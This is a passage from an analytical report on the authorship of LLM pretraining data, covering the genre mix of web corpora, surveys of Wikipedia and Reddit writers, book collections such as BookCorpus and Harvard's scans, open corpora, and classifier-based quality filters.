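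Sharoff made the same count for ukWac, a collection of pages that researchers gathered by crawling British websites in 2005. Promotion made up 11% of ukWac but only 2% of OpenWebText, while argument made up 19% of ukWac and 42% of OpenWebText. Readers chose OpenWebText's pages by upvoting them, and people upvote arguments much more often than advertisements. News, reference material and academic writing together made up about 19% of ukWac but only about 8% of OpenWebText. The ukWac figure is close to WebOrganizer's figure for edited exposition, although the definitions differ.

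This is a mixed result for the moral argument. A corpus that is two fifths argument gives a model many examples of people defending their judgments, but some of those examples come from political blogs and forum disputes. In any case, OpenWebText is now mostly of historical interest. It has about 7.8 billion tokens, roughly 0.25% as many as the open corpus Dolma. When developers moved to trillions of tokens, they needed far more text than Reddit's users had recommended, so they went back to the broad crawl.

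### Personal perspective in web text

A lot of everyday moral judgment appears in descriptions of people's choices and feelings, but a genre label doesn't indicate whether a page contains them. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) measured this in Dolma by scoring about 13 million three-sentence passages on features of storytelling, including emotion, thought, conflict and how far a passage presents events from a particular person's point of view. People annotated 400 passages, a large model labelled tens of thousands more, and the team trained two small programs to score the rest.

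Most passages scored near the bottom of the five-point scale for point of view, emotion, thought and conflict, even though Johnson and colleagues had deliberately selected more stories than a random sample would contain. Their averages therefore don't apply to Dolma as a whole, where high-scoring passages are probably even rarer. Dates and place names were much more common in the sample.

Johnson and colleagues used WebOrganizer to compare genres. Creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections scored high for personal point of view. Among Dolma's sources, Reddit and Project Gutenberg books scored high for both point of view and conflict, while Wikipedia scored low. Models may learn how people judge one another partly from accounts of what people did and felt, and much of that material comes from informal writing and fiction. However, the researchers didn't measure moral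 judgment, which can also appear in text that doesn't tell a story, such as an editorial condemning a policy.

The study also gives reason to be cautious about relying on genres, because pages within a genre varied, on average, 89% as much as pages in the whole sample. Software documentation was fairly uniform, but creative writing varied slightly more than the sample as a whole. Two personal blogs can be as different from each other as a blog and a news article, so a figure such as 22.9% for blogs covers many kinds of writing.

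### Which view the unfiltered web favours

The evidence on genre favours the ordinary-web view. Informal writing by individuals and the pages of businesses and other organisations make up more than 60% of WebOrganizer's sample, and edited exposition makes up a little over a fifth. Commercial text is also slightly more common than news in the HPLT counts. The educated-writer view implies a much larger share for edited exposition, at least before developers use quality filters to change the proportions.

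The cleaned web contains a substantial minority of professional writing, so the strongest statements of the ordinary-web view go too far. About one token in eleven in WebOrganizer's sample comes from a news article, and only one in 45 comes from spam or ads. Karpathy called articles like those in *The Wall Street Journal* "extremely rare", but his claim can't be compared exactly with these figures. He was talking about random documents in a private dataset, and Wettig and colleagues had thrown away 88% of the raw tokens before they counted. Many of the news articles may also be well below the *Journal*'s standard.

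The narrow-group view is harder to assess with these data because genre labels don't indicate an author's country, class or sex. British and American news is prominent in OpenWebText, which fits the view, but that corpus reflects the choices of Reddit's users.

The majority claim could also be true if it is only about schooling. If people with degrees wrote all of the edited exposition, they would need to have written 36% of everything else to reach half of the tokens, which is possible.

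## Who writes web pages, encyclopedias and forums

Blogs, company pages and comments mostly determine whether graduates wrote half of the crawled web, and their authors seldom mention where they studied. The best evidence about these authors comes from site owners' descriptions of themselves and from surveys of people who use the large platforms. Both suggest that web writers are more likely to be graduates than adults in general are, but neither measures how much of the text graduates wrote.

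### Individuals and organisations in AboutMe

Lucy and colleagues built AboutMe, a collection of 10.3 million English-language websites, from 24 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2020 to 2023. They looked for web addresses containing "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and dropped a site if more than one page could have been its main "about" page. This probably removed many sites with several authors, such as magazines that give each contributor a biography page.

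They counted a site as an organisation's if the address contained "about-us" and as an individual's if it contained "about-me" or "bio". A plain "about" could mean either, so they trained a classifier on 10,000 pages from each of the two clear groups. It relies on pronouns and people's names, since a page full of "I" and one person's name probably belongs to an individual. It scored 89% on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect labels. Businesses whose "about" page tells the founder's life story were among the hardest to classify.

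By this method, 7.7 million of the sites belong to organisations and 2.6 million to individuals. But each site counts once, so a company with five pages counts as much as a blogger with five thousand posts. Organisations' pages also tend to be shorter. In WebOrganizer's count of tokens, individuals' informal writing has a larger share (35%) than organisations' and sales pages (27.5%).

A program that recognises place names found a country for 63% of the sites. The United States is the country mentioned most often on nearly half of these sites, and the next most common are the United Kingdom and India. However, a manual check of 200 "about" pages suggested that roughly a fifth of sites aren't based in the country they mention most. All the sites are in English, so they can't show how authorship differs between languages.

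### What individual site owners do

To find occupations, Lucy and colleagues labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a small language model to pick out the words people use for their own roles. The model scored 90% on the same measure. About 2.0 million individuals' pages mention at least one role, with an average of 5.5 per page. The roles can be past jobs, hobbies or family ties, so a retired teacher who paints and has grandchildren may count as a teacher, a painter and a grandmother. "Artist", "director", "designer" and "photographer" are among the most common. "Professor" came up about 88,000 times, slightly more often than "realtor", the American word for an estate agent, at 81,000.

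The table gives the ten most common occupation families, which come from a US government classification.

| Occupation family | Websites | Examples of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 1,100,000 | Artist, writer, photographer |
| Production | 620,000 | Designer, engineer, mechanic |
| Community and social service | 452,000 | Therapist, pastor, activist |
| Computing and mathematics | 365,000 | Engineer, developer, scientist |
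| Education and libraries | 308,000 | Teacher, professor, curator |
| Healthcare practitioners | 300,000 | Nurse, doctor, midwife |
| Management | 291,000 | President, manager, dean |
| Architecture and engineering | 288,000 | Architect, technician |
| Business and finance | 250,000 | Analyst, accountant, investor |
| Personal care and service | 205,000 | Trainer, stylist, caregiver |

These counts add up to about 4.2 million, more than twice the number of individuals' sites with any role, because one person can have several occupations and one word can belong to several families. For example, "designer" counts towards both arts and production, so many of the 620,000 sites under production may have nothing to do with factories.

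Even so, the list looks very different from the general workforce. Food service, transport, construction and office support employ tens of millions of Americans, but none is in the top ten. Teachers, doctors, architects and accountants usually need a degree, which partly supports the educated-writer view. The largest family is harder to interpret because it includes novelists, wedding photographers and footballers, whose schooling varies a lot.

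The list also reflects who needs a website. A photographer or a therapist in private practice has to attract clients, while a bus driver has no commercial reason to publish a page about the job. Many of these sites may therefore contain little more than prices, opening hours and a short biography. A bus driver who likes writing may post on a forum instead, and AboutMe doesn't cover forums.

### Writers missing from AboutMe

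AboutMe leaves out everyone who writes on other people's sites, because they have no "about" page there that a crawler could match to their writing. Comment sections, user reviews and question-and-answer forums supply about 11% of the tokens in WebOrganizer's sample. AboutMe also leaves out anonymous bloggers and the owners of spam sites.

Hired copywriters are harder to notice because their text appears under someone else's name. Suppose a dentist pays an agency to write twenty pages about gum disease and dental implants. If the "about" page describes the dentist, an auditor will credit all twenty pages to someone with many years of university education, though the copywriter may have a degree in English or may have left school at eighteen.

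The data can't show whether men are overrepresented either, as the narrow-group view claims. Lucy and colleagues chose not to extract race or gender, because people seldom state them on these pages and a program's guesses could easily be wrong. Surveys of particular platforms do collect this information.

### Surveys of Wikipedia's editors

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, surveys its contributors every two years. The latest published survey ran in March and April 2024, according to the foundation's *Community Insights*. *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025), by Wiki Education, a group that trains students and academics to edit Wikipedia, gives the results on gender. Worldwide, 80% of editors identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, and people could choose more than one answer. In the United States, women make up 16% to 18% of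 editors.

The most useful figures on schooling are much older. They come from an April 2011 survey, available in 22 languages, that more than 5,000 editors completed. *Now Available* (Price, 2011) reproduces the results.

| Highest level completed | Editors in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Primary school | 9% |
| Secondary school | 30% |
| Undergraduate degree | 35% |
| Master's degree | 18% |
| PhD | 8% |

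Altogether, 61% had a degree, compared with about a third of adults in the United States today. The US has a higher share of graduates than most countries. The 61% understates how educated the adult editors were, because 13% of the respondents were aged 12 to 17 and another 14% were 18 to 21. If nobody under 22 had finished a degree, graduates made up 84% of the editors aged 22 and over. Some of the younger editors were presumably working towards a degree.

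All of these figures depend on who agrees to answer. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights 2025 Test* describes its staff's usual procedure, in which they email eligible editors, who then opt in through a two-step process. Bayer's *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users* (2024) covers a separate survey from 2023, which academics advertised in a banner on Wikipedia. More than 100,000 people started the 200-question survey, but only 10,576 finished. People willing to answer 200 questions, mostly about an encyclopedia, are unlikely to be typical of its users and may well have more schooling.

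The bias can be large. In a discussion below the article, Bayer cites a 2012 paper that corrected an earlier survey for differences in people's willingness to take part. It estimated that women made up 22.7% of American editors in 2008, higher than the uncorrected figures from later surveys. Nobody seems to have made a similar correction for schooling, but it would have to be very large to bring editors down to the general population's level of schooling.

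Wikipedia is therefore the clearest example of a web source written mostly by educated people, and its editors are also mostly men, which fits the narrow-group view. But it is a small part of the crawled web. Knowledge articles, including those from other reference sites, make up only 3.6% of the tokens in WebOrganizer's sample.

### Surveys of Reddit's users

The best data on Reddit users come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports a survey of 5,022 American adults conducted between February and June 2025. About 40% of those with a degree said they used Reddit, compared with 28% of those with some college education and 15% of those with a high school diploma or less. About a third of American adults have a degree, so these rates imply that graduates make up roughly half of the country's adult Reddit users.

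By the standard response-rate calculation, only 29% of the households and individuals the pollsters approached took part. The pollsters could partly correct for this because the US Census Bureau publishes how many adults have each level of schooling. If too many graduates reply, they give each graduate's answers less weight. Researchers who survey Wikipedia's editors or Reddit's commenters have no census of those groups to compare their respondents with.

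Other platforms attract different people. Gottfried and Park found that Americans without a degree are more likely than graduates to use TikTok, a video app. Daily use of X, formerly Twitter, hardly varies with education, as 11% of graduates and 9% of people with no more than a high school diploma visit every day. An auditor would be wrong to treat all social media text as the work of one kind of person.

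Reddit's users also differ from one another. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025), based on an August 2025 survey, describes the people who regularly get news there. They are more educated than the average American, and 41% are graduates. That is the highest share among the ten platforms in the survey, but lower than the rough estimate of half for all Reddit users. Men make up 67% of the group, and people under 50 make up 85%.

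Both surveys cover adults in the United States, but Reddit also has teenage users and users in many other countries. The surveys also describe Reddit in 2025, but a pretraining corpus contains posts from earlier years. The share of American adults who use the site rose from 18% in 2021 to 26% in 2025, so many of today's users wrote none of the older posts.

Question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, matter less for the crawled web. They supply only 0.8% of WebOrganizer's tokens, so even a perfect survey of their users could hardly change the total. Journalists matter more, since news articles supply 9.0%. The newsroom figures that Gururangan and colleagues collected cover race and pay, so we can learn little from them about schooling. But even if every journalist had a degree, news would supply less than a fifth of the text needed for graduates to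 have written a majority.

### Why a survey of users is not a survey of tokens

On most platforms, many people only read, some write occasionally and a few write constantly. A survey counts each of them once, but a language model learns only from what they write.

The table compares two versions of an invented forum with 1,000 users, of whom 500 have a degree. In both versions, 900 users only read, 90 have written 1,000 tokens each, and ten have written 50,000 tokens each. The versions differ in how many of the ten heaviest writers have a degree.

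| Group | Users | Tokens written | Graduates in version A | Graduates in version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 900 | 0 | 453 | 447 |
| Occasional writers | 90 | 90,000 | 45 | 45 |
| Heavy writers | 10 | 500,000 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 590,000 | 500 | 500 |

A survey of all users would show that half are graduates in both versions. But graduates wrote 145,000 tokens, or 25% of the text, in version A and 445,000 tokens, or 75%, in version B. The difference comes entirely from six people, and a survey of a few hundred users might miss all of them.

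The same uncertainty applies to Reddit. Pew's interviewers asked people whether they ever use the site, and someone who reads one thread a month can answer yes. Half of American users are estimated to be graduates, but graduates could have written a quarter of the comments or three quarters. To narrow this down, researchers would need to ask a sample of users about their schooling and, with permission, count the words in each person's posts.

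It also applies to Wikipedia, where a relatively small number of people wrote most of the text. The 2011 survey counted each editor once, so graduates' share of the text could be higher or lower than 61%. Counting edits would not show their share either, because a single edit can correct a comma or add a whole article. Several people may also have worked on the same sentence, which makes it unclear who wrote it.

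An average for a whole platform can also be wrong for one part of it. Even if graduates wrote half of Reddit's text, they might write nearly all of a forum on medieval history and very little of one for apprentice electricians. This matters for the moral argument because the posts with the most moral judgment, such as quarrels about family and money, may come from different users than the posts about software. Developers change the mix again when they choose what to keep. For example, Soldaini and colleagues removed the shortest Reddit posts from Dolma, which excluded people who only ever write a line or two.

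### African American Language in open corpora

Researchers can also look for a group of writers by the language they use. Many Black Americans use African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar. For instance, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for this variety and found very little of it.

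They used a classifier that other researchers had developed on Twitter posts, and counted a document if African American Language was its most likely label. In most of the corpora, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents met this condition, including 0.07% in C4 and 0.12% in Dolma. The share was lowest, at 0.0009%, in FineWeb-Edu, whose developers kept only pages that a classifier had rated as highly educational.

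Even these small figures are too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 that the classifier had picked out. They found features of the language in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which contain words that the classifier associates with Black speakers but hardly any sentences.

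Of the texts that did have features of the language, the readers judged that 51% were unlikely to be a native speaker's work. Most of these didn't seem to have a human author. The rest included advertising from companies' social media accounts and forum posts by people who appeared to be imitating Black speech, often with exaggerated features.

These rates allow a rough estimate for C4. The classifier gave about 60,000 documents a probability of at least 50%. If the readers' judgments hold for all of them, about 25,000 contain the language and a native speaker probably wrote about 12,000, or around one in every 30,000 documents in the corpus. The true number is higher, because some documents with lower probabilities must also contain the language, but even several times as many would be a very small share of the corpus.

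Much of what remains is not everyday writing. About 12% of the documents that the classifier identified in C4 share at least eight consecutive tokens with hip hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues could determine the type of website for only 5% of the texts, because the rest came from sites that were not in their list of popular websites. Most of that 5% came from entertainment sites, and many others came from technology sites, a category that includes forums and social media.

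This audit doesn't measure how many authors are Black, because many Black Americans don't use African American Language, and those who do may switch to standard English when they write for strangers. Deas and colleagues compare the corpora with the US population, which is also a little unfair because people all over the world write in English.

The findings support the narrow-group view because these training corpora contain very little of how a community of millions talks among its own members, and part of what they do contain comes from song lyrics, advertisements and imitations. The findings also give reason for caution about inferring authors from style. If half of the texts that sound like one group of people came from someone or something else, a page that sounds educated may not have an educated author either.

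### Estimating schooling without measuring it

None of these audits recorded the writers' schooling. Auditors have relied on substitutes, such as occupation. When Lucy and colleagues tested how quality filters treat different site owners, they measured social status by each occupation's salary and by prestige ratings from other researchers' survey. They had prestige ratings for 59% of the 780 roles and salaries for 64%, all from an American perspective. Both measures tend to rise with schooling, but a well-paid estate agent, for example, may have no degree.

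Gururangan and colleagues came closer to measuring writers' education with their school newspapers, because they knew how educated the adults in each school's area were. But the newspapers were written by teenagers, who were too young to have degrees. A researcher could also estimate the schooling of each site owner in AboutMe from the average for their occupation. This would work fairly well for doctors but badly for the artists, directors and designers who are so common in the collection.

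Without direct measurements, we can only work out what a graduate majority would require. If graduates wrote all of the edited exposition in WebOrganizer's sample, that would account for 21.9% of the tokens. This assumption is generous, since even on Wikipedia 39% of the editors in the 2011 survey had no degree. If graduates also wrote half of individuals' informal writing, in line with their estimated share of American Reddit users, that would add 17.5 points, for a total of 39.4%. To reach a majority, they would still need to have written about a quarter of the text in the remaining categories, which is mostly organisations' pages, sales pages, tutorials and lists.

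If graduates wrote only a third of the informal text, they would need to have written nearly two fifths of the remainder. Marketing and communications staff often have degrees, so either figure is possible. But some of the remainder consists of catalogues, search results and tables that a program assembled from a database, and these pages are not the work of an educated writer even if the company's employees are well educated.

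## Who writes the books and academic papers

Books and papers seem the most likely part of a corpus to have educated authors. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, credits books with "superior data quality" compared with web pages. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, call them "carefully edited". Both papers are describing the text rather than its authors. The category is also broad, since the collections that developers can draw on range from free vampire novels to law books in Harvard's library.

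### BookCorpus and its self-published novels

Researchers in Toronto and at MIT collected BookCorpus around 2014 for a system that matched films to the books they were based on. Google later used it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT models. It had almost no documentation until Bandy and Vincent obtained a copy and examined it for *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021).

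All the books came from Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own e-books. The collectors took free books of at least 20,000 words. No publisher had chosen or edited these books, although some authors may have hired an editor.

The collectors of BookCorpus reported 11,038 books, and the textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) still gives about 11,000, but Bandy and Vincent found 7,185 unique books. The files were sorted into 16 genre folders, and a book with several genre labels could have a copy in the folder for each.

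| Copies of each book | Different books | Files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,255 | 4,255 |
| 2 | 2,101 | 4,202 |
| 3 | 741 | 2,223 |
| 4 | 82 | 328 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 7,185 | 11,038 |

The larger figure therefore counts files, while the smaller one, 7,185, counts books. The number of readable books is slightly lower because 98 of the files were empty.

Romance was the largest genre, with 26% of the files, followed by fantasy with 14% and science fiction with 7%. The vampire folder had 600 files and the literature folder had 330. Duplicates elsewhere in the collection make romance look less common than it was. A folder can hold only one copy of each book, so the 2,880 romance files are all different books and make up about 40% of the 7,185 different books in the collection. Bandy and Vincent describe the collection as "Not a significant source of nonfiction."

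They also estimated how many people wrote BookCorpus. On Smashwords in 2021, 29,272 authors had published 65,556 free books. Applying that ratio to BookCorpus's 7,185 books gives about 3,200 authors. (The published estimate is 3,490 because the calculation used 7,815 books instead.) A few of these people probably wrote much of the text, since the most prolific tenth of authors supplied 59% of the words in Smashwords' free books. Nobody asked them about their schooling. Many Smashwords authors write as a hobby alongside another job, which may or may not require a degree.

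BookCorpus is now mostly of historical interest. It has just under a billion words, so it would make up less than 0.1% of a corpus the size of Dolma. But it shows that book text doesn't have to come from professional authors and publishers.

### Books3 and the shadow libraries

Books3 is much larger, with about 197,000 books, many of them from commercial publishers. The programmer Shawn Presser created it, and it became part of the Pile, an early open corpus. The host of Books3 removed it after a copyright complaint in 2023, according to Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) in *Common Corpus*. Most of what we know about its authors comes from a preliminary look by Gururangan and colleagues, in which writers of popular fiction topped the list.

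A list of the most frequent authors is a poor guide to the whole collection. A romance novelist with eighty titles will rank far above a historian with three. Popular fiction could dominate the top of the list even if most of the books were serious nonfiction by people who each wrote one or two. Finding the real proportions would require assigning every title to a genre and counting the tokens in each genre.

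Book sales give a rough idea of what a collection of popular titles would contain. The World Economic Forum's *This is how big data can predict the next best-seller* (2018) reports an analysis of a decade of American hardcover bestsellers. About two thirds of the fiction titles were in plot-driven genres such as mystery, romance and thrillers, and only 800 books counted as literary fiction. Among the 2,025 nonfiction bestsellers, almost half were memoirs and biographies. Women and men wrote about equal numbers of the fiction bestsellers, but men wrote most of the nonfiction. Developers don't necessarily choose bestsellers, so the books used for training may differ from these figures.

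Some developers have used a more varied selection. *YuLan* (2024), a report on an open Chinese-English model, lists Books3, Project Gutenberg, popular Chinese e-books, textbooks in both languages, and about 150,000 Chinese books on subjects such as the humanities, science, education and politics. The textbooks fit the view that educated writers produce the training text far better than the popular novels do, and a training report that only says "books" doesn't show how much of each was used.

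Shadow libraries, websites that offer copyrighted books and papers without permission, are larger still. Court records show that developers have used them. Three authors sued Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and in June 2025 the US judge William Alsup found that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. At least five million of them came from Library Genesis, one of the largest shadow libraries. Anthropic later bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand, and had the bindings cut off and the pages scanned.

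The ruling is unusually good evidence about a private developer, but it concerns how the company acquired books. The company may not have trained on every copy it owned, and the copies can include several editions of one title. The ruling also doesn't break down the seven million copies by genre, so they could be any mixture of novels, manuals and monographs.

Outside researchers have started to make such a breakdown possible. In *MajinBook*, Mazières and Poibeau (2025) matched records from the shadow libraries Library Genesis and Z-Library with pages on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books. Their catalogue lists more than 539,000 English-language books from three centuries, with genres, dates of first publication and measures of popularity. It would still give a biased picture of the libraries because it includes only books with Goodreads pages, and the researchers favoured books that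 began as digital files over scans, which probably excludes many obscure and older academic works.

### Harvard's library scans

Old library books are easier to study because their copyright has expired and librarians have catalogued them. Harvard and Google began scanning the university's collection in 2006. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting 1,075,899 scanned volumes in *Institutional Books 1.0*. They released the text of the 983,004 that they believe are out of copyright. These contain 242 billion tokens, about 8% as many as Dolma.

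English accounts for 44% of the tokens the team detected in the collection, German for 17% and French for 14%. Italian, Latin and Spanish follow, with 2% to 4% each. About a third of the volumes had no usable date. Of the rest, 89% dated from 1820 to 1920.

The researchers sorted the books by subject using a small program trained on library records that cataloguers had already labelled by subject. The program used details such as the title, author, year and language, and it agreed with the existing label on 97.8% of test records. These are the largest subjects, as a percentage of all volumes.

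| Subject | Percentage of volumes |
|---|---|
| Language and literature | 23.8 |
| Law | 12.9 |
| Philosophy, psychology and religion | 11.6 |
| Science | 11.2 |
| Social sciences | 5.1 |
| Agriculture | 3.7 |

This is a scholars' library, very different from BookCorpus. More than a tenth of the volumes are in the category that includes moral philosophy, though that category also includes hymn books and works on the mind. The library is a good place for developers to look for long texts that argue about right and wrong.

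The authors' schooling is hard to judge by modern standards because few people went to university in the nineteenth century, and many universities refused to admit women. Neither Charles Dickens nor the moral philosopher John Stuart Mill had a university education, so a count of degrees would class them both as uneducated. It makes more sense to describe most authors in a library like this as highly literate people from a small, privileged part of their societies, which is close to the narrow-group view.

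The books also reflect the moral views of their time, and Cargnelutti and colleagues warn that they contain racism, sexism and colonial attitudes. A Victorian treatise can defend an empire with numbered premises and replies to objections, so a model could learn both careful argument and conclusions that most reflective people now reject.

### Books, papers and government text in open collections

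Two recent collections show how much of each kind of text developers can gather without infringing copyright. Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile from 30 sources of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text, mostly in English. Langlais and colleagues, most of them at the French company PleIAs, built Common Corpus, which has about two trillion tokens of similar text in many languages.

The table groups their sources by kind. The Common Pile figures are shares of file size after cleaning, while the Common Corpus figures are shares of tokens, so small differences between the columns mean little. A dash means the collection has no separate category or only a trace of such text.

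| Kind of text | Common Pile (%) | Common Corpus (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 19.1 | 14.1 |
| Out-of-copyright books | 7.5 | 11.9 |
| Old newspapers | – | 18.5 |
| Old books and newspapers, not separated | – | 13.5 |
| Open scholarly books and textbooks | 0.9 | – |
| Patent office documents | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Other law, government and finance | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Program code | 14.1 | 14.2 |
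| Forums, wikis, web pages and other | 15.6 | 7.1 |

Most of this text was written by people doing their jobs, such as scientists, patent attorneys, officials and reporters. In that sense, these collections fit the educated-writer view much better than the crawled web does. But patent documents, which have little to do with morals, make up more than a third of the Common Pile and a tenth of Common Corpus.

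Books make up a smaller part of the Common Pile and Common Corpus than the projects' names might suggest, and most of them are old. The Common Pile has about eight times as much out-of-copyright text as open scholarly books and textbooks. Its older books include a large natural history library and works from the Library of Congress and Project Gutenberg. Common Corpus has more text from old newspapers than from sources listed as books, and the true gap may be wider because a German source counted here as books includes historical newspapers and magazines. Many of the reporters who wrote for these newspapers had left school young.

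Court opinions may be the best match for the educated-writer view in either collection. Judges usually have legal training, must give reasons, and often answer the losing side's arguments. American court decisions make up about 4% of the Common Pile. Debates in the British parliaments make up another 0.5%, and they also contain plenty of moral argument. But the court decisions go back more than three centuries, so the early ones have the same problem as the Harvard books.

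These collections are also a poor guide to what commercial developers use. Copyright law keeps out nearly all modern novels and most modern journalism, but companies may obtain these works by buying, licensing or copying them. The collections also overlap little with ordinary web corpora. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of pages overlapped between their collection and the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a corpus of cleaned web pages.

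A test by Kandpal and colleagues suggests why developers don't just replace the web with such text. They trained small models that differed only in their training data, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on a reweighted version of the Common Pile matched or slightly beat the one trained on FineWeb on tests of school science and academic knowledge. But it scored 39.9% on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, while the FineWeb model scored 48.2%. The researchers cite earlier work showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on training text of certain topics and genres, such as personal blogs, hobbies and sports, which are rare in the Common Pile.

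The gap was much smaller on a test of reasoning about social situations, at 39.4% against 40.3%. That test is closer to moral judgment, but the models were small and guessing would score about 33%. The result is therefore weak evidence that professional text teaches social understanding as well as the web does.

### The authors of research papers

Academic papers come closest to what the premise describes. Most of their authors have a doctorate or are working towards one, and reviewers check many papers before publication. But authors can post preprints on arXiv, a free online archive, before any reviewer has read them.

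Scholars seem to write enough to matter as a source of training text. The Allen Institute's main collection of papers covers 81.1 million articles in English, many only as abstracts. The Common Pile includes the full text of 6.1 million openly licensed papers from a dataset derived from that collection, plus 3.8 million from a US archive of medical research. The scientific part of Common Corpus has 19.2 million documents, including theses and book reviews, and they average about 14,600 tokens each.

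Nearly 85% of the scientific documents in Common Corpus are in English, which also gives some support to the narrow-group view. Their authors aren't necessarily American or British, because researchers in most countries publish in English to reach an international audience. UNESCO estimates that only about a third of the world's researchers are women. Neither figure shows who wrote the papers in a particular corpus, because open licences are more common in some fields and countries than in others.

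Few of the papers are about moral questions. Kandpal and colleagues list the fields of the openly licensed papers in their main academic source, and a paper can belong to more than one field. Medicine accounts for 39% of the papers, biology for 24% and environmental science for 16%. Psychology accounts for 6%, sociology for 2%, and law and philosophy for less than 0.5% each. There are almost 90 medical papers for every philosophy paper. If philosophy papers are of average length, the ones in this source make up roughly 1/2,300 of the Common Pile.

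Academics outside philosophy also discuss ethics. Medical researchers may write about whether doctors should tell patients about an uncertain diagnosis, and many economics papers are about fairness, but researchers who study enzymes or soil seldom discuss such questions in their papers.

The subject of a paper doesn't matter if we only ask whether its writers are graduates. On the earlier assumptions about the unfiltered web, graduates wrote 39.4% of the tokens, before counting any company pages, sales pages or tutorials. If a developer adds papers written entirely by graduates to text like this, the graduates' share reaches half when papers make up about 17.5% of the total. Academic PDFs make up nearly 14% of the Olmo 3 mix, so they could bring the graduates' share close to half on their own, although the rest of that mix differs from the unfiltered web and developers can change any source's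 weight.

### What editing adds to a book

Adding books has a less certain effect on the count of graduates, since anyone can write a novel. A defender of the premise could answer that a publisher's editing makes a book careful whatever the author's schooling. An author who left school at sixteen may spend a year on a manuscript before an editor questions the structure, a copy editor corrects the sentences and a proofreader checks the result. Very few blog posts get this much attention. The argument works well for commercially published books in Books3 and for the print books that Anthropic bought, but not for BookCorpus, where authors could upload whatever they liked.

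Scanning can also introduce errors into carefully prepared text, because the software that turns page images into text misreads worn type and unusual fonts. In a French newspaper from 1793, for example, Langlais and colleagues' tool could not recognise 41% of the short strings of text it checked. Kandpal and colleagues kept only 35 of the 96 gigabytes in their natural history library after removing text in other languages, duplicates and badly scanned pages. Harvard's books scanned better, averaging about 88 out of 100 on two measures of scan quality.

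A more serious limit is that editors mostly work on different problems from the ones the moral argument is about. The editor of a thriller checks that the plot makes sense and that the detective's eyes stay the same colour. If the hero tortures a suspect and the book presents this as justified, the editor has no duty to ask for the opposing case. The editor or expert reviewers of a philosophy monograph would ask for it, so careful editing tests the moral reasoning in the monograph but not in the thriller.

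Genre fiction still contains a lot of moral material, since a romance novel can spend hundreds of pages on whether someone was right to lie, leave or forgive. But models would be learning from storytellers with all levels of schooling, whose characters often act first and find reasons later.

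## Whether quality filters favour educated writers

Developers can raise the share of educated writing in a corpus by adding books and papers, or by discarding part of the crawl. Edited exposition makes up 21.9% of the tokens in WebOrganizer's sample of the crawled web. Its share rises to 45.3% among the pages that score highest on a filter for educational value, but only to 26.7% among those that score highest on another common filter, which rewards resemblance to chatbot conversations and simple explanations. The choice of filter therefore matters a lot for the educated-writer premise, although neither filter uses information about authors.

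### How a classifier filter works

Many quality filters are classifiers, and developers usually build them in four steps.

1. They choose reference texts that they consider good.
2. They train a small program to tell the reference texts apart from random web pages.
3. They run the program on every page in the crawl, and it gives each page a score for how closely it resembles the reference texts.
4. They keep the pages above a cut-off, or they pick pages at random with better odds for higher scores.

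The simplest filters score a page by its words. If "century" is more common in the reference texts than on random pages, it raises a page's score. "Checkout" lowers the score if it is more common on random pages. Some versions also use pairs of neighbouring words. These filters don't assess arguments or check facts, so a false claim in the style of an encyclopedia can score as well as a true one.

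### What three filters learn from

The filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3 in 2020 best fits the view that quality filters favour educated writers, because its reference texts were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. Lucy and colleagues note that OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores instead of using a strict cut-off, so some low-scoring pages stayed in.

Later researchers found other reference texts more useful. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared filters by training models that differed only in their data. With GPT-3's kind of reference texts, a model averaged 37.5 on 22 standard tasks, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect result. With the researchers' own choice of reference texts, the average was 41.0.

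Half of the DCLM team's reference texts came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers, largely from OpenAI's GPT-4. The other half came from the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each question with its top answer, and used only pairs whose answer had a score of at least five from readers' votes. It then kept the 10% of crawled pages that the filter scored highest. Nobody has surveyed the schooling of the Reddit users who wrote these answers, and the GPT-4 answers have no human author. The filter used for Olmo 3 has similar reference texts.

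The team also tried selecting pages by how prominent their website is in the web's network of links, a possible sign of a reputable publisher. It sorted the sites into five groups by prominence, but none of the groups produced a better model than a random sample of all the pages.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a filter that uses ratings instead of reference texts. Meta's language model Llama-3-70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching. The FineWeb team trained a small program to imitate these ratings, ran it on a corpus of 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. A looser version with a cut-off of 2 has 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

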